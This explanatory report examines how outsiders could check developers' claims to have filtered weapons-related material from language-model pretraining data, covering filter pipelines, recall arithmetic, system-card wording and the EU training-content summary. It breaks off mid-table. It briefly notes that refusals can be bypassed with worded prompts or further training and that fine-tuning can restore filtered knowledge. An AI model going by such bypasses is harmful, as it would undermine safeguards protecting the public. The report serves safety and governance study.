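# Verifying developers' claims about what was filtered from pretraining data

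## What a filtering claim says, and what outsiders would need to check it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a large language model. The model processes a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts its internal parameters (weights) until it predicts the next word or word fragment (token) well. In the process it learns facts, including dangerous ones. Some developers therefore remove selected material, such as text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, before training starts. This is called pretraining data filtering, and a developer's public statement that it has done this is a filtering claim.

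Developers filter pretraining data because knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in place, and users can get around the refusals with cleverly worded prompts or further training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from a long run of failed attempts that a capability present after pretraining is extremely hard to remove. A developer's claim to have filtered the data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer may also use the claim in a wider safety argument, that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon because it never learned how. The people who have to judge that argument usually see neither the data nor the training run.

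### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a filter. The team, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted a model that lacked "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapon maker would need. They ran a corpus of about 410 million web documents through a four-step filter.

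1. Keyword blocklist. The team had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target topics and ended up with 6,178 of them. A simple program then searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the corpus, went straight into the training set.
2. Classifier score. The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on some 198,000 labelled examples. It gives each passage a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the target knowledge.
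3. Threshold. The team chose a cut-off, 0.0105, which is very low on that scale and so errs towards removal. One passage above it was enough to condemn a whole document.
4. Removal. Documents above the cut-off left the corpus, and other documents took their place so that the amount of training text stayed the same.

In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even the full pipeline added less than 1% to training compute, so a developer who claims to have run a filter is claiming to have done something that takes little extra compute.

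Some developers add human review. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a CBRN filter at Anthropic that scores every document and removes those above an adjustable threshold. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of material they wanted to remove. This kind of review can find documents that were flagged by mistake, but not documents the filter missed, because reviewers never see those.

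A developer could use "filtering" to describe several methods, some of which don't fully remove the text from training. Hazardous passages often sit inside otherwise ordinary documents, so Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. In one variant they replace the token with a placeholder; in another the token stays in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from the unwanted topic, so text on that topic is still used in training.

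### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a filter works: recall, the share of hazardous documents it removes, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents it removes. Lowering the score at which the filter removes a document raises both.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the target documents in the team's labelled test data (its recall). Between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were targets (its precision), depending on the test set. These figures may not hold for the web. The original labelled collection consisted almost entirely of scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on it may do worse on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. They added rewritten papers and machine-labelled web pages to reduce this problem.

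Recall can be calculated exactly only when the correct label for every document is known. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) meets this condition because it uses synthetic short stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material, and the researchers can set the error rates themselves. For a real web corpus, any recall figure is an estimate from a labelled sample.

Small error rates produce large numbers of errors at the scale of a modern corpus. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has 10 billion documents and 1 in 100,000 is hazardous, for a total of 100,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 95% recall catches 95,000 of them and leaves 5,000 in the training data. If the filter also has a 1% false-positive rate, it discards about 100 million harmless documents, so fewer than one in a thousand of the documents it discards is hazardous.

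The example also shows that the volume of removed data, which a developer can disclose without much risk, is almost useless as evidence. The filter removes about 100.09 million documents at 95% recall and about 100.05 million at 50% recall. Either way, the developer can truthfully report removing 1% of the corpus, but 5,000 hazardous documents remain at 95% recall and 50,000 at 50%. Randomly checking the retained text does not help much either, because at 95% recall only about one retained document in two million is hazardous.

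Whether 5,000 documents are enough to teach a model anything dangerous depends on what they contain. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, suggests that small amounts can matter. It trained on English documents with occasional snatches of French, and Rathi and Radford recall that its developers could still get basic French out of it. In Rathi and Radford's own experiments, however, deliberate filtering was effective even with a poor classifier, given enough pretraining compute, once they lowered the classifier's threshold and accepted more false positives. At such a threshold, a filter aimed at weapons biology will also remove a good deal of ordinary biology, which gives a developer a commercial reason to stop short of the strictest setting.

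### Four claims in one sentence

A sentence such as "we filtered hazardous data from pretraining" can carry four separate assertions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Component | What the developer asserts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Process claim | A stated filter ran on the data | The filter's code, keyword list and threshold, with logs of the run |
| Residue claim | Little or no hazardous material was left | The retained documents, with independent labels for a sample of them |
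| Training claim | The released model was trained on the filtered data and on no undeclared data | A reliable record that ties every training stage to the final weights |
| Effect claim | The model lacks the hazardous knowledge as a result | Tests on the model, ideally beside a twin trained without the filter |

The process claim can be true while the residue claim is false. In the worked example, an honest developer runs a good filter and still leaves 5,000 hazardous documents behind. The same can happen when the developer and the reader mean different things by "hazardous". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining filtering for "harmful content", but the categories it names are personal data and sexually explicit or similar material, and it leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. That description doesn't tell a reader whether bioweapons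 material was filtered. Even a reported residue of zero depends on the labeller. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that its "0%" pool of unsafe images is 0% only by the standard of the automatic labeller that built it.

A filter can run exactly as described and have no effect on what the model knows. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic saw this in one of their experiments. Their best classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 on test documents, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used a lighter classifier for a first pass and the best one for a second. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble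 real web pages. The lighter classifier lowered the score when they used it alone, and they kept that version. They knew the seemingly stronger filter had failed only because they had a comparison model.

The residue claim can also be true when the effect claim is false. Some documents improve a model's performance in a hazardous field without stating any of the hazardous facts, and a filter that looks for the facts will pass them. The effect claim, read strictly, covers only knowledge in the weights, so a model that satisfies it may still help when a search tool supplies the information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

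The training claim is false if the developer filters one corpus but also trains on another that is unfiltered. Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter stage on selected high-quality text, which tends to contain more science. In *Deep Ignorance*, about 30% of the tokens in this stage came from academic and encyclopaedic sources, and the blocklist flagged 9.36% of its documents, compared with 8.42% in the main corpus. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both. A developer who filtered only the main corpus could describe that corpus accurately and still release a model trained on hazardous papers.

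Finally, a model can score low on a hazard test even if nobody filtered its training data, because the model is small or the corpus happened to contain little on the subject. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, found that their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had any effect.

### Why outsiders lack the evidence

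Most of the evidence in the table's right-hand column stays with the developer. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) note in *ExclaveFL* that claims about datasets and training come without proof and that people accept them on the developer's reputation. Their proposed remedy is for models that several organisations train jointly, but the same problem arises in ordinary training.

Developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret. The choice and mixture of data affect how good a model is, so publishing the corpus would help competitors. It would also help people bring legal claims, since the mere presence of a text in a dataset can amount to a copyright or privacy violation, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. But developers have also shared little of the information that would reveal neither the mixture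 nor the texts. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) listed several developers that had mentioned filtering harmful content and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or what success they measured.

Developers also have a safety reason not to disclose what they filtered. A list of removed documents would help anyone looking for hazardous material find it. Reuel and colleagues illustrate the problem with LAION-5B, a public image dataset that consists of web addresses and descriptions. If its maintainers deleted the addresses of harmful images, anyone could find them by comparing the old version with the new one. But hiding the deletions would make the maintainers' work harder to check, because open change logs are one of the few ways outsiders can see how a dataset is handled. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models and code but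 withheld its dataset of filtered pretraining documents as a precaution. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the researchers wrote that they could be "relatively transparent" because the knowledge they filtered was only a stand-in for the dangerous kind. A developer who filters real weapons material can safely disclose less, and even a detailed keyword list could be nearly as revealing as the documents.

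Repeating the training to check a filtering claim would be expensive and would still leave some doubt. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the team did not train them to compete with other models of their size. Each run still took 128 high-end processors about five days, and a $476,000 compute contract covered the project's pretraining runs. Leading commercial models need vastly more computing power. Guo and colleagues also point out that training is not fully deterministic, so the same code and data may produce a somewhat different model.

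A record of pretraining alone cannot support an effect claim about the model people use, because a released model has usually been through several more training stages, each with its own data. New material can put back what the filter took out, and even harmless-looking data can weaken the filter's effect. In *No Safe Dose*, further training on exclusively safe images raised the rate of unsafe output from every image generator tested. That result concerns a tendency to produce certain pictures, so it may not carry over to factual knowledge in language models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their low biothreat scores after further training on Wikipedia text. But their scores often rose after training on documents full of deliberately false biology. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing the answers without learning true facts.

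### Who might check

Members of the public can read the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. They can also query the model through a website or programming interface, but Guo and colleagues consider it impossible to verify training claims through such an interface. In the European Union, they can also read a summary of the training content, which the AI Act requires providers to publish.

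Independent researchers start from the same documents, and what else they can check depends mostly on how open the model is. If they can download the weights, they can inspect the model's internals and retrain it to see whether hazardous knowledge comes back easily. A few developers release more than the weights. For example, the providers of Apertus, an open model, also publish its training data and code. If a model is closed, researchers can do little more than ask it many questions.

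A contracted auditor sees what the contract allows, which can include internal documents, staff interviews or a supervised look at the data. The developer normally decides the scope and pays for the audit, and the auditor normally promises confidentiality, so the public may see only the auditor's conclusion.

Regulators have legal powers instead of a contract. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must tell the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises them) about their training data, including how they cleaned and filtered it, when it asks. But a description of a filter is not the filtered data, and regulators and auditors without the data have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour, for instance with tests that estimate whether a particular document was in the training set. Reuel and colleagues judge that the existing methods for doing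 this lack robustness.

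## Reading the wording in system cards

The easiest way to check a filtering claim is to read it closely. Developers usually make the claim in the model's system card, often in a single sentence. Reading cannot show that a filter ran, but it can show how much the developer has claimed about weapons material, which is almost nothing in the cards quoted below.

### Turning a sentence into checkable statements

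Developers rarely put everything they publish about a model's data in one place, so the reader first has to collect it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sentence on filtering is near the front, under "Model Data and Training". In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it is near the end, after the test results. Google often points to an older document. The data processing entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (February 2026) only directs readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, dates that card to November 2025, so it cannot cover data that Google added between then and February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card (August 2026) also refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

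Developers edit cards after release, so a dated copy is worth keeping. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in its first four weeks, though none changed the sentence about data.

Some statements that sound like claims about filtering pretraining data describe other safeguards and should be set aside. xAI's "narrow, topically-focused filters" against chemical and biological weapons abuse screen users' requests to the finished model, not its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card, covers two products with the same weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but because the weights are identical, data filtering cannot explain the difference between the products.

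In its card for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic attributes any cyber skill to general capabilities "rather than targeted training". That means Anthropic did not set out to teach the skill, which is different from removing the material that teaches it. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data". Alignment here concerns how the model behaves, and OpenAI could have changed the composition by adding text rather than removing it.

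The reader can then put eight questions to whatever is left.

| Question | An answer that someone could check | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which topics? | A definition with examples on both sides of the line, such as nerve-agent production (removed) and general toxicology (kept) | Process, residue |
| Which training stage? | A list of every corpus, including the late-pretraining mix and the fine-tuning data, marked as filtered or unfiltered | Training |
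| What method and threshold? | The type of classifier or keyword list, the cut-off, and what happens to a flagged document | Process |
| How much was removed? | The share of documents or tokens, with the size of the corpus | Process |
| What recall, on what test set? | The recall figure, with the size and origin of the labelled sample | Residue |
| Which model versions? | The names of the released models that the claim covers | Training |
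| Who checked? | The name of an outside party and a description of what it saw | Any |
| What effect? | Test scores beside those of a model trained without the filter | Effect |

The amount of data removed is almost no evidence of a filter's recall, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The amount is still worth asking for, because an auditor who later sees the logs can compare them with the published figure.

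When a developer's statement leaves a question open, the reader should assume the weakest interpretation that makes the statement true. For example, xAI writes that it performs filtering "such as de-duplication and classification" on the training data "to ensure data quality and safety". De-duplication removes repeated copies of a text, whatever its subject. Classification sorts documents into categories, which could be languages or levels of quality. The phrase "to ensure" states an aim, not a result. xAI could therefore have written this sentence truthfully without removing any documents about weapons. It may have removed some, but a safety argument can't rely on this sentence to show that it did.

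### What the cards commit developers to

The table below grades the wording in five developer documents and, for contrast, two research publications. Besides the cards already mentioned, it includes Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and the page for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises each model's training and safety tests. The grades concern only weapons material. A question counts as answered if the developer's wording is specific enough for someone with access to test, and as partly answered if it only narrows the possibilities.

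| Document | Wording | Answered | Partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information" | Versions | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" | Versions | Stage, method |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The same ten words | Versions | Stage, method |
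| Google, Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly" | Versions | Stage |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast, 19 September 2025 | "data filtering procedures on the training data, such as de-duplication and classification" | Versions | Stage, method |
| Chen and colleagues, research post, 19 August 2025 | "pretrained models from scratch on the filtered dataset" | Topics, stage, method, effect | Recall |
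| O'Brien and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025 | A step-by-step account of the pipeline | All except outside checking | Outside checking |

The only question that all five developer documents answer is which model they are about.

In its sentence, OpenAI names only one target, personal information. *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which OpenAI had to publish under EU law, also mentions "safety filtering" of some public datasets, again without giving a topic. The card's description of sources is also shorter than before. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, listed the public internet, third-party material, and information from users, trainers and researchers, while the Astra card refers to "diverse datasets".

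Anthropic uses standard wording, and the June and September versions differ only in how the sentence opens ("Throughout the training process" and "In the course of its training"), so readers can't tell from it whether the filtering changed between the models. Anthropic also does not appear to rest its safety case on filtering. It treats Sonnet 5.5 as having "CB-1 capabilities", a level on its scale for chemical and biological risk, and released it with the same protections against misuse as an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, so it is not claiming that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

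Google names more kinds of filtered content than the others: pornographic material, violent material, and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse imagery. Weapons information could fall under its phrase "irrelevant or harmful content", but Google doesn't say so. Google also writes that it filters "on a case-by-case basis", so the filter may not have run on every corpus.

xAI puts its statement in a section headed "Transparency", which it introduces as a way of giving the public more visibility into how it develops its models. The account of data and training there is three sentences long. The same card gives a score of 85.2% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, so whatever xAI filtered, a reader should not infer an effect claim from the word "safety".

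All of these documents describe models whose developers have since released newer ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), and Zvi reviews the system card for that release in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google has released Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*). A filtering statement about an older model applies to a newer one only if the developer says that both started from the same pretrained weights or that the same filter ran on the new data.

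Anyone judging a recent model should therefore start with its own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate section on data and training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts its "Model Training" section under safety and security mitigations, so a statement about filtering there would be part of the safety case. For xAI, the card to read after Grok 4 Fast's is the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026).

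### What a specified claim looks like

The post by Chen and colleagues comes from Anthropic, which also made two of the vague statements in the table. The researchers name the topic (CBRN weapons) and describe six ways of detecting it, from matching hazardous names to using a large language model with written instructions. They set the threshold for removing a document at a score of 0.939.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of filtering by training pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. They report both this drop and a 33% reduction, which counts only the part of the score above guessing (8.7 points before filtering and 5.8 after). A system card that gave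 only the 33% figure would sound much more reassuring than one that gave only the 2.9-point drop, though both are correct.

The researchers don't report how much data they removed or name a released model trained on the filtered data. The lighter classifier they settled on had an F1 score of 0.94 on the machine-written test documents, but they don't report its recall separately. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so the same score is possible with a range of recalls. Recall is lowest when precision is perfect, which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.94 / 1.06, or about 0.89. Even on this artificial test set, the classifier could have missed up to about 11% of the hazardous documents.

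O'Brien and colleagues do better because they report recall separately and released the models their claims are about, so outsiders can run their own tests.

Rewritten in this style, xAI's sentence might read as follows. The details are invented, and xAI has claimed none of them.

> We removed documents that give methods for making or spreading chemical or biological weapons from all of this model's pretraining data and all of its later training data. This statement covers only the version we released in September. A search for 5,000 specialist terms picked out candidate documents, and a classifier removed every candidate that scored above 0.1. This removed 4% of the documents. Outside biologists chose 300 hazardous web pages that we had not used to build the filter, and the filter caught 285 of them. A government institute read the logs and repeated this recall test. This model scored 35%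 on a test of weapons knowledge, compared with 70% for a model of the same size that we trained without the filter.

Someone with the right access could now check whether each sentence is true. The size of the test set matters as much as the recall figure. If the filter catches 285 of 300 pages, its recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92 to 97%. If it catches 19 of 20, its recall is also 95%, but the interval is about 76 to 99%. For a corpus with 100,000 hazardous documents, as in the earlier example, the first interval means that between 3,000 and 8,000 remain, and the second means that between 1,000 and 24,000 do. Both ranges assume that the test pages resemble the hazardous pages in the corpus.

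### Reporting standards and training data

No widely used standard covers answers like these from developers. The closest is STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*) drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM is a checklist for judging how fully a developer has reported a test, so a badly designed test can still score highly if the developer describes it well.

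The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to one test. Evaluators ask whether the developer has explained:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
- how many questions there are, and how graders scored the answers;
- which model version the developer tested, with which safeguards switched on, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's best performance;
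- the results, with their uncertainty and any alternative test conditions;
- how human experts, or some other comparison, performed;
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

None of the criteria concerns training data, so a developer could meet all of them without saying whether it had filtered anything. But two of them would suit filtering claims well. McCaslin and colleagues ask for results under alternative conditions, and the obvious one would be a model trained without the filter. They also ask for "falsification" conditions, which for a filter would mean stating beforehand what test score would show that it had failed.

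In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts graded the text independently, the three researchers settled disagreements together, and the companies then had a chance to object. Grading a developer's statement about filtering calls for similar judgement, so a second reader would help there too.

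Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three reports, and 8 were met in full. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers prompted the model, and stating what would have falsified the conclusions. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-reported test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. Tests in the o3 report ranged from 8 of 22 to 11 of 20.

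Reed and colleagues did not grade statements about training data, since STREAM has no criteria for them. Their findings still matter for effect claims, which rest on the same kind of test. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used a harder format that required the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A developer comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one could miss a real difference in the same way.

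The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, awards points when developers disclose particular facts, including some about their data. In the December 2025 edition, the *Google Transparency Report* gives Google 0 for data acquisition and 0 for usage data. The usage-data question covers the five largest sources, by volume, of data from the developer's own products. Both questions concern where the data came from, not how it was filtered. But a reader who does not know what went into the corpus cannot tell how much hazardous material the filter had to find. Because the index rewards disclosure, even a perfect score would rely on the developer's own statements.

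### Why developers say so little, and whether the reasons hold

Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold the removed documents and the keyword list, but not the answers to most of the eight questions. xAI publicly names the weapons topics that its request filters cover. Chen and colleagues published their topic, method, threshold and effect, but left out the list of hazardous names they compiled. An attacker might infer from a low recall figure that the model is worth probing, but an attacker with access could find that out by asking the model questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for a filter.

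Commercial secrecy justifies withholding the mixture of data sources, and perhaps the share removed from each source, since competitors could partly infer the mixture from those shares. They would learn very little from a single share for the whole corpus. Developers also have limited time, because they write these reports on what McCaslin and colleagues call aggressive commercial schedules. But Anthropic's June and September sentences are almost the same, and a developer could reuse a detailed paragraph just as easily if its filter had not changed.

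A precise statement also carries more legal risk than a vague one, because it is easier to prove false and some regulators can penalise false statements. This gives developers a reason to be vague, especially if they are unsure what their filter did and lack good records of it.

It may also be that the filter played little part in the decision to release the model. OpenAI has promised, in a policy that McCaslin and colleagues quote, to publish any context about a model's development that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If a developer keeps a promise like that and publishes no specific claim about filtering, outsiders have no reason to give the filter weight either. A filter may still have run, though. Anthropic's researchers built and tested a CBRN filter in 2025, and the sentence in the Fable 5 card would be true whether or not the company used it on that model.

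## What the EU's public summary of training content reveals about filtering

Developers decide what to write about data in a system card, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Providers must fill in a fixed form, which the European Commission published with guidance on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

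The duty to publish a summary covers any model that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, including open-source models. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Providers must publish the summary by the day of release. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

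The Commission's form has no field for recording whether a provider filtered out weapons material, although a compulsory form would be a natural place to include one.

### Whom the summary serves

The European Commission wrote the template mainly for people with legal rights over the training data. Its notice lists copyright holders first, then people whose personal data a provider may have used. It also mentions consumers, companies that build products on the model, competitors, and researchers. Researchers come closest to someone judging a filtering claim, since the Commission hopes they will study the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". But the Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, and it deliberately kept providers' precise curation methods confidential. Filtering is part of curation, so a provider can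 complete the form correctly without mentioning its weapons filter.

Under paragraph 26 of the notice, the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, order corrections and, if needed, impose fines. It will not go through the training data work by work or check whether the provider used particular content. That makes sense for a document aimed at rights holders, because a publisher who sees signs in the summary that its work was used can pursue the provider through mediation or the courts, and has a financial reason to do so. Nobody has a comparable right to keep a paper on nerve agents out of a training set, so there is no one to follow up on signs of hazardous material.

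Members of the public can't easily complain about a poor summary. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

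### Looking for a filter, field by field

Anyone looking for evidence of filtering can get something from most parts of the template, but usually something indirect.

| Section of the template | What the provider gives | What it reveals about a weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Size and type of data | One of three size bands for each type of data, after pre-processing | Nothing about the amount removed |
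| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a general description of the rest | Where hazardous text may have come from |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Types of data, and names only if already public | Very little |
| 2.3 Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, types of site and the top 10% of domains by size | Where hazardous text may have come from |
| 2.4 to 2.6 User, synthetic and other data | Mostly yes-or-no answers with short descriptions | Other material that the filter should have covered |
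| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of removal measures | Filters for unlawful material only |
| 3.3 Other information | Anything the provider volunteers | Whatever the provider chooses to disclose |

The summary gives the size of text data in one of three bands, which are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A developer that collected 40 trillion tokens would tick the top box whether its filter removed nothing, 200 billion tokens (0.5%), or 29 trillion. An exact figure would not help much, because the Commission asks for the size after pre-processing and before training. Readers would also need the size before filtering to work out how much the developer removed.

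Providers must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. The Commission again measures size after pre-processing, so filtering can bring a dataset below the threshold. Suppose a provider's public text comes to 1,000 billion tokens, including 35 billion from a collection of scientific papers (3.5%). If the filter removes 10 billion tokens from that collection, 25 billion remain out of 990 billion, or about 2.5%, and the provider no longer has to name it. A collection that needed heavy filtering is more likely to fall below the threshold.

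The Commission also tells providers not to list a filtered version of a dataset as a separate dataset. A provider that removed every weapons document from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, would therefore enter "Common Crawl", just like a provider that removed nothing. However, a provider that used only part of a large dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part. It could mention a weapons filter there, but "we kept high-quality pages" would also meet the requirement.

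If a provider says which edition of Common Crawl it used, an outsider can search the same files and estimate how much hazardous material they contained before filtering, but not how much the filter removed. Most providers leave the edition out, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

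For websites that the provider scraped itself, the template requires the names of the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content the provider took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A complete list could disprove a crude claim, such as "we excluded all preprint servers", if a large preprint server appeared on it, but it could not confirm the claim because the remaining domains stay hidden. It also would not show which documents a filter removed from a listed domain. The AI Accountability Lab found in August 2026 that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra instead gives categories, including academic, research and patent repositories. These show that the crawl covered places where hazardous science is likely to appear, so a weapons filter would have had material to remove.

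### What the source list adds to the training claim

The summary helps verify the training claim more than the other parts of a filtering claim. System cards often describe pretraining data but are vague about later stages, while the Commission wants the summary to cover data from every stage, including fine-tuning. A provider that omits a corpus it trained on is breaking the law, and anyone who later sees its records can compare them with the summary.

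The summary's source list shows where a filter would have had to run. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed and other private datasets, the company's own crawl, some user chats and coding sessions, text generated by other models, and printed texts that the company acquired. A filter tuned on web pages may do worse on some of these.

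Training data can also include synthetic text, which is written by another AI model. OpenAI reports that it produced synthetic data for Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and various specialised models. If an older model had learned hazardous biology and wrote about it, its outputs could carry some of that knowledge into a newer model, even if the newer model's web data was clean. The Commission asks providers to link to the summaries of the models they used to generate synthetic data, so a reader can in principle trace the sources back one generation. It does not count the use of AI models to clean data as synthetic data, so a provider that used a language model as a filter has no reason to mention it in that part of the summary.

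The dates also help distinguish pretraining data from data for later stages. OpenAI collected some of Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September. Anthropic's most recent data for Opus 5 is from July 2026, the month it released the model. Data obtained so close to release was almost certainly for later training stages, so a claim that covers only pretraining doesn't apply to it.

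All these checks are weaker when the entries are vague. OpenAI describes its unnamed private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts", and Anthropic uses a similar phrase. Almost any dataset that turned up later would be consistent with those descriptions.

### Why lawful but hazardous science has no field

Section 3.2 of the template looks the most relevant to filtering, but it covers only the removal of content that is illegal under EU law. It gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples of removal methods. The European Commission singles out child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. It asks for a general description, without trade secrets or details of internal practice, and excludes "data selection practices", such as selecting data to make a model more capable.

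Section 3.2 could cover some weapons content, such as a bomb manual from an extremist forum, because EU rules on terrorist content include instructions for making weapons or harmful substances for terrorist purposes. It would not cover most of the text that a CBRN filter targets, such as a peer-reviewed paper on how a virus becomes more transmissible or a textbook chapter on the chemistry of toxic compounds, because that text is lawful to publish. A provider that removes such documents is selecting its data, not removing illegal content. One could argue that the exclusion applies only to selection that makes a model more capable, whereas a weapons filter makes it less capable. Even on that reading, a provider has no duty to report the removal of lawful text.

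A provider could report details of its filtering voluntarily, and the Commission encourages providers to go beyond the minimum. Most sections have a space for additional comments. The one in 1.3 could hold the size of the corpus before filtering, and the one in 2.1 could say which datasets the filter covered. The filter's topic, method, threshold and recall could go in 3.3, an open box for other information on data processing, although the Commission had in mind information that helps people exercise their rights. OpenAI entered "N/A" in that box for Astra, and Anthropic entered "Not applicable" for Opus 5.

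### How well the first providers filled in the template

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conducted the first systematic study of the summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They broke the template into 242 metrics, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave contact details. An evaluator scored each metric as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), with more weight given to important metrics, and a second evaluator checked the results.

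The researchers combined the scores into two grades. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. Optional fields counted towards the grade, so providers gained by filling them in. The calculation excluded fields that did not apply.

A search had found five public summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a leading commercial developer except possibly Microsoft. Microsoft's document was a data card for its Phi-4 model, laid out like the EU's template but not labelled as the legally required summary.

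| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency of the data processing section |
|---|---|---|---|
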